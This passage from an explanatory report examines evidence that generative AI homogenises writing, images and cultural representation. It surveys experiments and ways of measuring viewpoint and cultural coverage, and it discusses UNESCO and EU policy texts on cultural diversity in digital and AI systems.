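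Long, inclusive answers may also not be the whole reason for the similarity. If they were, shorter answers should have fewer words in common, but in the data from Lake and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo, another tuned model, answered the disputed questions at about a quarter of the length of Llama 2's chat version, and its answers had more words in common with one another (0.45 against 0.36).

### What happens when people write with AI

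A model's tendencies affect culture mostly through the people who use it. The usual starting point is an early experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, which asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Of the people who could request an idea, 88% did. A separate group of 600 readers then rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help.

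Readers rated stories by writers who could request five ideas from AI 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how suitable and publishable a story was) than stories written without AI. Before the task, each writer took a quick creativity test, which involved listing ten words as different from one another as possible. Writers with high scores gained little from AI. For writers with low scores, access to five ideas raised ratings of how well written their stories were by up to 26.6% and brought their work level with that of the high scorers.

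The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one GPT-4 idea raised a story's average similarity to the others in its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small, but they equal about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of similarity scores in the group without AI. Stories written with access to GPT-4's ideas were about 5% closer to those ideas than stories written without help. This suggests that writers stayed closer to the first idea they saw than they otherwise might have.

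Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off. Each writer has a good reason to use the tool, and someone who reads only one story cannot see the loss of variety. The analogy helps explain why some people want to require diversity instead of leaving it to users. But whether the group is worse off depends on how much weight one gives to a small loss of variety when many of the stories have become better.

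*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment on whose habits writers converge on when AI suggests text. The 60 Indian and 58 American participants had each lived in one country their whole lives. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI, while others had GPT-4o suggest the next few words whenever they stopped typing for a tenth of a second.

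The suggestions clearly favoured Western culture, and "is pizza because" and "festival is christmas" were among the most common phrases. Nobody had told the model to do this, and in a preliminary check it switched to Indian suggestions once the text was clearly Indian. The slant therefore had most influence at the start, before the writer had settled on a subject. For example, someone who pauses after typing "My favourite festival" gets Christmas, unless they have already mentioned Diwali.

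With the suggestions on, people within each country wrote more alike, and the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans'. Even when Indian participants wrote about their own food and festivals, they more often described them as a Western outsider would. A count of the pieces that mentioned Indian festivals would not have shown this change.

Text from accepted suggestions made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one, so the similarity of the essays partly reflects the similarity of GPT-4o's phrases. The essays may therefore be weak evidence of whether the writers themselves had changed. The similarity could still do harm, because readers see the finished text whoever composed it. The Indian participants also had to work harder for the same benefit. They accepted more suggestions, altered them in more of their essays and gained less speed from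 each one.

The sample may understate the cultural distance between Indians and Americans. Agarwal and colleagues note that Indians who do online tasks for mostly Western clients are probably more familiar with American culture than most Indians are. On the other hand, participants had more reason to accept the tool's suggestions than someone writing to a friend about Diwali would. They were paid a fixed sum and had to write at least 50 words on each topic, so accepting a suggestion was the quickest way to finish.

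### Pooling the experiments

*Does generative AI make us think alike?*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer, pools the results of 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI with people working without it. Together, their 61 measurements of the effect show a small but statistically significant increase in similarity when people use AI. The meta-analysis found no sign that the result depends on journals' preference for publishing positive findings.

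*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a short conference paper on the same analysis, reports a pooled effect of d = 0.334, where d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by how much scores typically vary within a group. If the scores in both groups follow the same bell-shaped curve, a randomly chosen piece of work made with AI will resemble its group more closely than a randomly chosen piece made without AI resembles its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

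According to Dolan, the effect was strongest when people had to generate ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker in very open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. The analysis found no clear differences between those open exercises, writing and visual art. The effect may be stronger for defined problems because they have fewer good solutions, so people who consult a model are more likely to choose the same one. If so, a specific request for cultural content, such as a slogan for a Diwali sale, would carry more risk of narrowing expression than an invitation to write about anything. Most of the 19 studies used text tools, and too few covered music to draw conclusions about it.

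Some studies tested people again on a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their ideas were still more alike than those of people who had never used it. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary because it comes from few experiments. In the Chinese newspaper article *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* ("Is AI making culture and thought more uniform?"), Liu (刘, 2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers secretly instructed an autocomplete tool to favour or oppose social media. The tool affected what people wrote, and surveys still found an effect on their opinions several weeks later. But the tool was deliberately slanted, and an ordinary model may have a much weaker influence.

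### Culture outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, many people did the same task with the same model, often under the same short time limit. Elsewhere, people choose their own subjects, use different products in different ways and can ignore the tools altogether, so the effect on culture could be smaller than in the experiments. It could also be larger, because millions of people consult similar models every day for years.

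Some studies in the meta-analysis compared real essays and artworks made before and after AI tools became common. They too found a small fall in diversity, but Dolan reports that there were relatively few such studies. These comparisons are also hard to interpret because other things changed in the same years, and researchers usually can't tell which of the later works involved AI.

Liu describes a study with one of the larger samples, more than 400,000 scientific articles. It found that after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers published more papers each, and the papers became more alike in content and style. It is hard to say how far this applies to stories or songs, because scientific writing was already highly conventional. Some of the similarity may also come from researchers following one another into fashionable subjects, one of which in those years was AI.

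Zhivar Sourati and a different group of colleagues examined more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, political speeches and Reddit stories. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the study, reports that writing styles are growing more similar while the overall meaning stays the same. It also describes an experiment within the study in which three models rewrote thousands of human texts. Rewriting reduced variation in the texts' complexity by 21% to 50%. In 87% of cases, the original and the new version scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning. Software that guesses personal traits from writing was six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten texts, so rewriting had removed some clues to who wrote them.

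In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening in the AI Era*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose nearly the reverse pattern, in which AI makes wording more varied while the underlying ideas converge. They tested this on personal statements by 372,793 applicants to American colleges and report that the link between creative wording and creative ideas has weakened.

The two accounts may both be right, because they concern different uses. A person who asks a model to polish a finished draft supplies the ideas and takes only the style from the model, so it makes sense that meaning survives and style converges. An applicant who asks for help with what to say may take ideas from the model as well. A pluralism requirement that tested only wording could therefore pass a system that steers every applicant towards the same story about overcoming hardship, while one that tested only ideas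 would miss the loss of regional or personal ways of writing.

The boldest claims go beyond these measurements. *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, an article by Grimmett from the University of Southern California, reports researchers' argument that chatbots are standardising how people speak, write and think, and that this could reduce humanity's collective wisdom. The article describes the researchers' work as an opinion paper, although a caption calls it "a new study". The paper draws on experiments like those above to predict an effect on society. The prediction may be correct, but nobody has yet measured a loss of collective wisdom.

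Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, is sceptical that culture will flatten so easily. Liu reports that Acerbi points to globalisation, during which the number of languages has fallen but new, smaller cultures have kept appearing. People also like to be distinctive, and may want this more if they fear readers will mistake their work for a machine's. Some writers already avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI. If enough do, before-and-after comparisons of published text will include both the convergence and the reaction against it, so a small overall change could be the net result of larger changes in opposite directions.

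## Measuring whose views and cultures are represented

To find out whose stories have gone missing, a tester has to compare the outputs with a reference set of human responses, viewpoints or population shares, because a rise in similarity between stories does not show who has been left out. The score depends heavily on which people the reference set covers.

### Choosing the reference set

National surveys are the most convenient reference set. A representative sample gives the share of people who hold each view, and a tester can check whether a system's answers match those shares or at least include the common views. Counting every person once is easy to defend in a democracy, but it favours majorities, because a system can leave out a small minority's views and still match the national figures almost exactly. National surveys also exclude people in other countries, which is a problem for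 a product with users all over the world.

Wu and Bodhwani use a hypothetical population of two equally large groups to show that a model can match national figures perfectly and still be wrong about each group. If the groups are the young and the old, and 80% of the young and 20% of the old prefer option A, then half of the population prefers it. A model that swapped the two groups' opinions would be badly wrong about both, but its national figure would still be exactly 50%.

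A tester can instead give each culture equal weight. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, average survey answers from six countries without regard to population, so Kenya counts as much as India. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a test set of ten countries, including Nigeria, Vietnam and the Netherlands, that differ in region, religion, political system and income. Equal weights greatly increase the influence of small cultures on the result and reduce that of people in large ones. India has roughly 250 times as many people as Norway, so each Indian would have about 1/250 of a Norwegian's influence.

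Giving each culture equal weight also gives power to whoever draws the boundaries between cultures. If India counts as one culture, Tamil and Bengali weddings both fall under a single share, but if each of its major language communities counts separately, India gets more than twenty shares. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if nobody's views change. Minorities within a country may gain nothing from equal weighting, because a national average can hide them whatever weight the country has.

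The reference set can also come from a community itself, through its members' writing or their judgments of outputs. This helps people whom outsiders tend to describe badly. Norwegians, for example, might choose bridges and salmon farms over fjords to represent their country. The approach is less useful to communities with few written records, and it can disadvantage members who disagree with the people who write most or volunteer as raters. A small group of raters also may not represent the whole community, so three Ghanaians' accounts of Ghanaian food should be treated as individual views. Testers separately need to consider whether the community consents to the use of its material.

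### Who decides which views are reasonable

After choosing the people, evaluators still have to decide which of those people's views belong in the reference set. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable view does not specify how much evidence or agreement is enough.

Whoever writes the list of options has much of the influence over which views are counted. Wu and Bodhwani point out that respondents cannot choose a view they were not offered, so a very diverse group of raters can still produce a narrow reference set. They want datasets to record who proposed each view, who judged it defensible and where the judges disagreed. The same problem affects the ratings that companies use in training. Ziems and colleagues note that annotators' judgements are treated as "human preferences", although project managers and clients often choose which values the annotators should prioritise.

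What counts as reasonable may also differ between groups, and researchers have barely begun to measure this. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 studies by the kind of pluralism they tested and the people they used for comparison. Only four tested Overton pluralism, and all four treated the population as one group. They found no eligible study that built separate sets of reasonable views for different countries or subgroups.

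### Coverage and validity

Once there is a list of views, two fractions describe how well an answer matches it:

coverage = (views in both the answer and the reference set) / (views in the reference set)

validity = (views in both the answer and the reference set) / (views in the answer)

Coverage falls when an answer leaves out views that people hold, and validity falls when it includes views that they don't. Suppose a population splits into five opinion groups on who should pay for a wedding, with shares of 50%, 30%, 10%, 6% and 4%. An answer that presents only the views of the two largest groups covers two out of five, so its coverage is 0.4 if each group counts equally. If groups are weighted by size, its coverage is 50% plus 30%, or 0.8.

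| Groups whose views the answer includes | Coverage by group | Coverage by population |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50%, 30% and 10% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 10%, 6% and 4% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| All five | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The answer scores 0.8 even though it leaves out three groups that together make up a fifth of the population. Population weights also give a developer little reason to add these groups, because including the smallest raises the score by only 0.04, compared with 0.2 if every group counts equally. If a pluralism requirement exists to protect non-dominant values, a population-weighted score is a poor way to enforce it.

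Counting by group also has a weakness, because the score depends on how finely the tester divides people. If the tester splits the largest group in half and the answer represents both halves, coverage rises from 2/5 to 3/6. Merging the two smallest groups also raises it, to 2/4. The weighted score stays at 0.8 in both cases, so it makes sense to report the two scores together.

Validity stops a system from gaining credit by listing as many views as possible. If the answer about weddings also included two views that nobody in the reference set holds, its coverage would still be 0.4, but its validity would be 2/4, or 0.5. An invented custom would lower validity but raise most of the diversity scores. The tester also has to count paraphrases of the same view as one view.

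A test of distributional pluralism can miss similar omissions. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The overall error looks small because moving a tenth of the answers would correct it, but the model has left out an answer that one person in ten gives.

A coverage score does not show which views are missing. Two systems could both score 0.4 even if one consistently leaves out religious views and the other leaves out a different group's views each time. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticises existing studies of Overton pluralism for not discussing which topics models include or exclude, or the consequences of leaving topics out.

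### Asking people whether an answer represents them

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the people who hold a view judge whether an answer represents it. For their benchmark, OvertonBench, they recruited a group of 1,208 English-speaking people in the United States that matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were about political disputes and 45 were about values in areas including work, religion and family life.

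Each participant received three questions. For each one, they wrote a short statement of their view and read answers from eight models. They rated how far each answer represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). Then they voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm used these votes to group people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, so nobody had to list positions in advance or guess people's opinions from their age or ethnicity. An answer covers a group's view if the group's average rating is at least 4. This is stricter than checking whether the answer mentions the view, since people may not feel represented by a brief mention. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, with every group counting equally.

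The models scored from 0.35 to 0.41. A system that satisfied exactly one group on each question would have scored 0.17, so the models represented more than one view. With population weights, their average score rose to 0.48. But a system that satisfied only the largest group each time would have had a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. The models therefore often failed to satisfy even the people with the most common view, possibly because people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it, which makes it harder for a large group's average to reach 4.

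Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised coverage to 0.69, so nearly a third of the views were still missing. The models' rankings depended on the topic. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score on the political questions and the lowest population-weighted score on the others.

The US sample limits what these scores can show. Many of the questions about values originally came from people around the world, but only Americans answered them here. A view about family duties that is common in Lagos but almost unknown in the United States would not have formed a group, so no model would have lost points for leaving it out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say that such scores apply to a particular context and that later versions should include other languages and countries.

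Small American groups are also hard to detect. The 1,208 participants answered three questions each, so each question had about 60 respondents. On gun control, roughly 5% of participants, or about three people, held a mixed position that accepted regulation but affirmed the right to bear arms. Their average rating would determine whether an answer counted as covering that view. A group that makes up 1% of the population would usually have one member or none among the 60, too few to detect.

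Repeating the study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict the ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a participant's own statement and their ratings of other answers. Its predictions on the political questions ranked the models almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.88. But its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average, hardly better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings. It also overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet enough to move it from seventh place to second, which would be a serious error if the score decided whether a product could go on sale.

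*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that an OvertonScore always improves as an answer includes more views, even though adding one group's view may reduce another group's approval and longer answers are harder to read. The formula does work this way, but people in the OvertonScore study could give a lower rating if opposing views crowded out their own, so the scores may partly reflect these drawbacks. The eight models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

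### Coverage without predefined groups

OvertonBench and PluralEval, a benchmark built from online discussions, sort opinions into groups. This is harder to do with stories, which can differ in plot, tone, style and too many other ways to list in advance. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) proposes a measure of coverage that needs no groups and treats each human text as something a model can reach or miss.

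1. The tester takes two separate samples of human texts, equal in size, and generates the same number of model texts. One of the human samples is the reference set.
2. The tester converts every text into an embedding and uses the distances between embeddings to compare texts.
3. The tester measures how far each reference text is from its fifteenth-nearest neighbour among the reference texts. The median of these distances becomes the radius.
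4. The model covers a reference text if at least one model text lies within the radius.

A model's coverage is the share of reference texts that it covers. Yang and colleagues use "in-boundary rate" for the share of model texts that lie within the radius of some reference text, which serves as a measure of validity. In their example, people suggest four uses for a rope: "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. It covers three of the four human ideas, for a coverage of 0.75, and two of its three ideas are close to a human one, for an in-boundary rate of two-thirds.

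Yang and colleagues divide the model's coverage by the coverage of a second, equally large sample of human texts. One set of writers would not cover everything that another set wrote, so comparing a model with a perfect score of 1 would be unfair.

They applied this to *Harry Potter* fan fiction, using about 4,400 passages of 200 to 250 words from a large fan archive, so the reference set was a community's own writing. Five open models, each at two temperatures, covered 47% of the human passages on average, while another sample of human passages covered 89%. Yet 97% of the models' stories were close to a human one, compared with 90% of the passages in the other human sample. The models' stories rarely strayed far from what was typical of the community.

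Models disproportionately missed unusual passages. In a closer look at one model, the human passages it reached were more likely to name familiar characters and places, such as Hogwarts, and had more dialogue. The passages it missed were more likely to have characters from outside the *Harry Potter* books or to be written in sentence fragments. Romances between a man and a woman were more common among the passages it reached. Romances between men were slightly less common among them, but this difference could be due to chance.

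The estimate of "about half" depends on the radius. The models' coverage relative to people's fell to 0.36 with a smaller radius and rose to 0.70 with a larger one. It stayed below 1 at every radius, so the evidence that there is a shortfall is stronger than the evidence for its size. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage from 40% to 53%, while adding more models to the pool brought diminishing gains.

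Coverage is also a fairly loose measure of similarity. When people and AI judges compared covered passages with the nearest model story, they found clearly similar themes in 52% of pairs but clearly similar events in only 32%. Another flaw, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the models wrote complete short stories on request, whereas the human texts were passages that fans had written for one another. This difference may explain some of the sentence fragments. The archive includes work only from fans who post it, and some may have contributed many passages.

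### Asking people about pictures of their own culture

In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested whether image diversity scores can stand in for the judgement of people who know a culture. They used three image models to generate pictures of 300 items from 64 countries, including foods, clothes, buildings and festivals. For each country, they hired three people who had its nationality and identified with its culture. These raters scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to appear in their country, how closely it resembled four real images and how likely it was to show the right item.

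The average score for appearing in the country was between 2.7 and 3.0. Rege and colleagues then compared the raters' scores with three automatic diversity scores. A rank correlation of 1 means that two scores always rise together, and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises.

| Diversity score | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score within a category | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
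| Visual difference between pictures of one item | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Visual difference when the prompt gives more or less detail | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.07 |

The Vendi score was almost unrelated to the raters' judgements, partly because Rege and colleagues calculated it for whole categories, such as dumplings, so it could not distinguish a good picture of one dumpling from a bad picture of another. On the other two scores, the more an item's pictures differed from one another, the less raters tended to recognise them as part of their culture.

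Banku, a Ghanaian food, helps explain why. When the prompt was only "banku", the model drew a bank. When the prompt added Ghana, it drew a man. It drew food only after the prompt described banku as a type of dumpling, and Ghanaians still saw a generic dumpling. The three pictures vary widely because the model has not learned what banku is. Pictures of well-known items such as spaghetti and meatballs look much the same however the prompt describes them.

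Rege and colleagues take the negative correlations as a sign of a trade-off between factual accuracy and diversity. But the correlations are weak and compare different items, so they don't show that making a system's pictures more varied would make them less accurate. Still, they show that a high diversity score is no evidence of good representation. The study also provides little information about disagreements within a culture, because it had only three raters per country and assigned each item to a single country.

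General popularity is also a poor guide. In public contests where users choose the better of two pictures, Stable Diffusion 3.5 would beat version 1.5 about 93% of the time, but its score for cultural representativeness was only about a quarter of a point higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash, used as a judge, often missed details that were wrong for the culture, especially in pictures from countries such as Nigeria, Ghana and Iran. The explanation it gave for its score of a picture of Chuseok, a Korean festival, described Chinese details as accurate.

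### Stereotypes and uniform groups

Stereotyping a group exaggerates what sets it apart, while treating it as uniform leaves out the differences among its members. The two often occur together. For example, a system that puts a dirt road in every Nigerian scene both stereotypes Nigeria and leaves out the differences among places there.

*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patterns in 160,000 pictures. Four image models made pictures of ten everyday subjects, such as a house, a car and a cooking pot, for each of 16 countries. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each picture from 1 to 5 for visible wealth and upkeep, and answered questions about details such as building materials.

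India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest in the pictures, with an average wealth score of 2.3, compared with 3.5 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Dirt or gravel roads appeared in 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria, while 85% of those in the United States showed paved roads. In one model's pictures, 99% of Egyptian houses were made of stone and 88% of British houses were made of brick.

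These figures alone don't prove stereotyping, because countries differ in wealth and a fair sample of Nigerian roads would include some unpaved ones. Basu and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on photographs taken by people in different countries. They measured variety with the effective number, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Objects scored 0.60 for variety of appearance in the real photographs and 0.44 in the generated images. Backgrounds scored 0.42 and 0.31. The variety of wealth was about the same in both, so the evidence that models make countries too uniform is stronger for how objects and backgrounds look than for how wealthy they appear.

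A model can also avoid one of these failures by making the other worse. FLUX.1's pictures averaged 4.7 out of 5 for upkeep, and the contrast between rich and poor countries was much weaker. But almost everything looked new and polished, so the model scored only 0.15 for variety of upkeep. Someone in Lagos might therefore not recognise the street shown, even if they were glad to see fewer potholes.

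Basu and colleagues' formula contains a reference set, although they describe their method as not needing one. A country gets the highest score for variety of wealth if its pictures are spread evenly from poverty to luxury, which is probably not true of any real country. To check Gemini's ratings, local people from 14 of the 16 countries rated a sample of pictures, and their ratings agreed fairly well with Gemini's. No raters were available for the other two countries, one of which was Nigeria.

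Surveys allow a more exact test, because they show how much people in the same group really differ. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four language models short profiles of real survey respondents and asked the models to answer as those people would. They then calculated how much of the variation in the answers came from differences between groups:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

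η² is 0 if liberals and conservatives give the same range of answers, and 1 if every liberal gives one answer and every conservative another. It rises if a model pushes the groups apart or makes the members of each group more alike, so it captures both stereotypes and uniformity but cannot distinguish between them.

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% of the variation among people and 60% to 69% in the models' answers. Models also exaggerated the differences between the 63 countries in an international survey. The more capable models were no better than the smallest one and often worse.

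The same models matched the overall American results quite closely when they gave a probability for each answer. This is a real case of a good national match hiding errors about groups, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to short demographic profiles, and a model might stereotype less if it knew more about the person. But many requests for cultural content contain only a label, such as "a Bangladeshi wedding".

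More detail can cause the opposite problem, as Chae and colleagues found when they used models to simulate survey answers from different countries. They measured how far each country's answers were from the all-country average, and compared the models' results with those of real people. A result of 100% would mean that the simulated countries differed from one another as much as the real ones do.

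| What the model knew about the respondent | Differences between countries, compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% |
| Country and a profile expanded from one line | 44–99% |
| Country and a detailed profile | 14–59% |

The models produced caricatures when given only a country's name and made the countries far too similar when given detailed profiles. Yet the detailed profiles usually did best on the standard measures, which compare each country's simulated answers with its real ones. A tester who relied on those measures would often have chosen the method that erased the most cultural difference. Some of the flattening may have occurred because Chae and colleagues drew the personal traits in the detailed profiles from the same list for every country.

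To see how easily a standard measure can miss flattening, the researchers also took the real survey answers and moved each country a fifth of the way towards the average. This left only 62% of the original difference between countries, but it added an error equal to just 0.5% of a typical model's error. Their own measure can miss errors too, because it records how much countries differ but not in which direction. A model that swapped India's answers with Germany's could still score 100%.

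Wu and Bodhwani suggest two checks that would catch many of these errors. The first is to measure whether naming a group brings the model's answers closer to those its members actually give, and not only whether the answers change, since a stereotype would change them too. The second is to include questions that different groups answer the same way. If Indians and Bangladeshis agree on a question, naming Bangladesh should barely change the model's answer.

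## Rules and proposals that call for diversity

Researchers can measure variety and coverage, at least roughly, but the texts that call for cultural diversity in AI make little use of such measures. The most developed of these texts are a UNESCO treaty and the digital guidelines that its parties are revising. The European Union's AI Act mentions cultural diversity in its preamble, Shur-Ofry has proposed multiplicity as a principle of AI governance, and developers have published documents on how their models should behave. An older EU quota, which applies to video services and not to AI, shows what an enforceable diversity rule can look like. It sets a numerical threshold for films and series in a catalogue. None of the other texts is known to set a minimum for how varied an AI system's outputs must be.

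| Text | Whom it binds | What should be diverse | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's 2005 Convention | States that have joined | Cultural expressions | Reporting and conciliation, no penalties |
| UNESCO's draft digital guidelines | Nobody strictly; they guide the same states | Training data, languages, the works people can find | None |
| Proposed UNESCO protocol | States that ratify it | Not settled | Not settled |
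| Multiplicity | Nobody yet | The options users see or know about | Depends on the law that adopts it |
| EU AI Act, recital 27 | Nobody | The people involved in AI, and culture in general | None |
| EU video quota | Video-on-demand services, through national law | The origin of films and series | National regulators |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic, by its own choice | Mainly the perspectives in answers | None from outside |

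### UNESCO's Convention and its digital guidelines

The Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions dates from October 2005 and grew out of arguments about trade. Governments that subsidised their film-makers or reserved airtime for local music feared that trade agreements would treat these policies as illegal barriers. The French senator Morin-Desailly recounts in *Proposition de résolution européenne visant à encourager l’élaboration d’un protocole additionnel* (2026) that France and Canada drove the negotiations while the United States resisted.

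The treaty therefore mostly protects a state's freedom to act. Parties "may" adopt measures such as subsidies and "shall endeavour" to create an environment in which people can make and see diverse works. Its strongest duty, in Article 16, requires developed countries to give preferential treatment to artists and cultural goods from developing countries.

Only states and the European Union are parties to the treaty. The International Federation of Coalitions for Cultural Diversity (IFCCD) counted 160 states in February 2026. The United States, where several of the largest AI developers are based, has not joined. Parties must report on their policies every four years, but they face no fine for neglecting their duties. If one party complains about another, the dispute can go to a conciliation commission, whose proposals they need only consider in good faith. A government would have to pass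 its own law before the treaty could affect a chatbot.

It is also doubtful that the Convention covers what a chatbot writes. It defines cultural expressions as those that result from the creativity of individuals, groups and societies and have cultural content. A scene that a model produces from the request "write a wedding scene" may not qualify, because the person contributed only those four words.

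UNESCO's current digital guidelines, the *Operational Guidelines on the Implementation of the Convention in the Digital Environment* (2017), give the parties a "strategic framework" for applying the Convention. They predate ChatGPT by more than five years. IFCCD reported that the parties decided in June 2025 to revise them to take account of generative AI. A draft, annexed to document DCE/26/19.IGC/7.b Rev., went before the Convention's Intergovernmental Committee, a smaller group of elected states, in Paris in February 2026.

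The committee did not send the draft on for approval. According to IFCCD, the committee allowed more time for review, and a further revision was due in the autumn. In the meantime, UNESCO held a public consultation, and IFCCD submitted comments to it in April. The parties next meet in full in 2027, and the 2017 guidelines stand until they approve new ones.

### Training data, minority languages and discoverability

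IFCCD's *Proposed Revision of the Operational Guidelines for the Implementation of the Convention* reproduces many of the draft's clauses with suggested amendments. Clause 2.1.1 would have states encourage ethical collection and labelling of training data, so that datasets represent a diversity of cultural expressions. Clause 6.1.4 would have them encourage the inclusion of cultural expressions from developing countries. A government might respond by paying an archive to digitise recordings of oral poetry. Neither clause specifies a target share, a method of measurement or which cultures a representative dataset would need to include.

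Clause 2.2.1 would have states support large language models in many languages, especially by working with minority and Indigenous communities to promote good datasets in their languages. Clause 2.2.2 encourages researchers, companies and language groups to work together on models adapted to the language groups' cultures.

Better data would help with one cause of poor representation, since a model trained on almost nothing about banku cannot draw it, but it is less likely to make outputs varied. Munk found that weddings were far more varied in Stable Diffusion's training data than in its pictures. Davey and colleagues found that models which translate well into a language tend to produce less varied output in it. A state could therefore fund an excellent Wolof dataset and get a model that writes fluent Wolof but tells the same story every time.

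Clause 2.4.2, which deals more directly with outputs, would have states help minority and marginalised groups to be fairly represented, both in how AI is governed and in the diverse works that people make and share. IFCCD questions how AI systems represent these groups and would prefer the clause to mention only governance. Under that wording, a community could have a seat on a company's advisory board without any assurance about how the company's model portrays it.

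Clause 2.3.1 concerns discoverability. *Comment la découvrabilité est devenue un enjeu politique majeur de la Francophonie*, an interview with the Montreal professor Destiny Tchéhouali, defines this as the capacity of works to be found and recommended online. A song can be available on a streaming service and still reach almost nobody if the service never recommends it. The draft clause covers national and local works, both on platforms with recommendation algorithms and in conversational tools such as chatbots. Suppose people in Dakar ask a chatbot for a film about a wedding and it suggests only Hollywood comedies. The clause would have Senegal take measures to make Senegalese films easier to find through the chatbot.

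A chatbot could fully comply with such a rule without varying its own writing. It might recommend Senegalese films to everyone who asked for a film, but still put a white gown and a lawn in every wedding scene it wrote. Another chatbot might write varied wedding scenes and never mention a Senegalese director. IFCCD wants the clause to refer to "original" human works so that nobody uses it to promote synthetic ones.

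Discoverability may do more for a culture than varied outputs, since it brings audiences and money to the people who make its films and books. But it helps only when someone is looking for an existing work. If a parent asks a chatbot for a bedtime story about a wedding, the chatbot will usually write one instead of recommending a book.

### Community consent and the case against promoting AI

IFCCD speaks for artists and other cultural workers, who have a financial stake in how governments treat AI. It cites a UNESCO report in which 79% of creators saw AI as a threat to their livelihoods. But some of its objections matter to anyone who wants AI systems to represent more cultures.

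The most important of these concerns consent. The draft clause on minority languages calls for "partnership" with the communities concerned, but IFCCD would make support for such projects conditional on a community's free, prior and informed consent. This standard comes from the law on Indigenous peoples' rights and means that the group agrees without pressure, before the work begins and with an understanding of what will follow. A right of consent would let a community stop a project that, as a partner, it could only object to. IFCCD wants the same condition on every inclusion measure in the draft.

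Some communities already set conditions on the use of their data. *Artificial intelligence and cultural cooperation* (Jambu, 2026) describes Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that develops speech recognition with international partners. The organisation wrote terms for its language data so that the communities concerned keep control. Such terms could let a community welcome a tool that works in its language while keeping ceremonial songs out of the training data.

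Consent is harder to arrange for a large or scattered group. Te Hiku Media can set terms for recordings it holds, but Bambara has millions of speakers in several West African countries and no single body that could agree for all of them. If a government consented on behalf of a minority it had mistreated, the safeguard could be worth very little to that minority. IFCCD's amendment leaves open who would speak for a community and what would happen if its members disagreed.

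Refusing consent also doesn't keep a community out of AI outputs. A model asked to portray one of the community's weddings will still do so, using whatever outsiders have published. Refusing protects the community's own recordings and texts, but may leave it portrayed worse than if it had taken part. The choice is especially hard if the only offer comes from a company the community does not trust.

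IFCCD also opposes the clause on training data from developing countries, which it reads as implying an exception to copyright. That reading seems strained, because the clause as IFCCD reproduces it mentions no exception, and a company could comply by paying for licences. But the clause doesn't mention payment either, so a state could encourage companies to use Ghanaian novels without doing anything for the novelists.

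IFCCD goes further and doubts that the guidelines should promote AI at all. Principle 1.2 of the draft would recognise a right for creators to use AI in the name of artistic freedom. IFCCD's president, Prieur (2026), told the committee in *Proposed revisions to the Operational Guidelines to the implementation of the Convention* that this was "an absolute contradiction" in a text meant to protect artists. His colleague Marie-Julie Desrochers added that the Convention is technologically neutral, meaning that its principles apply whatever technology people use and that it does not exist to promote any particular one.

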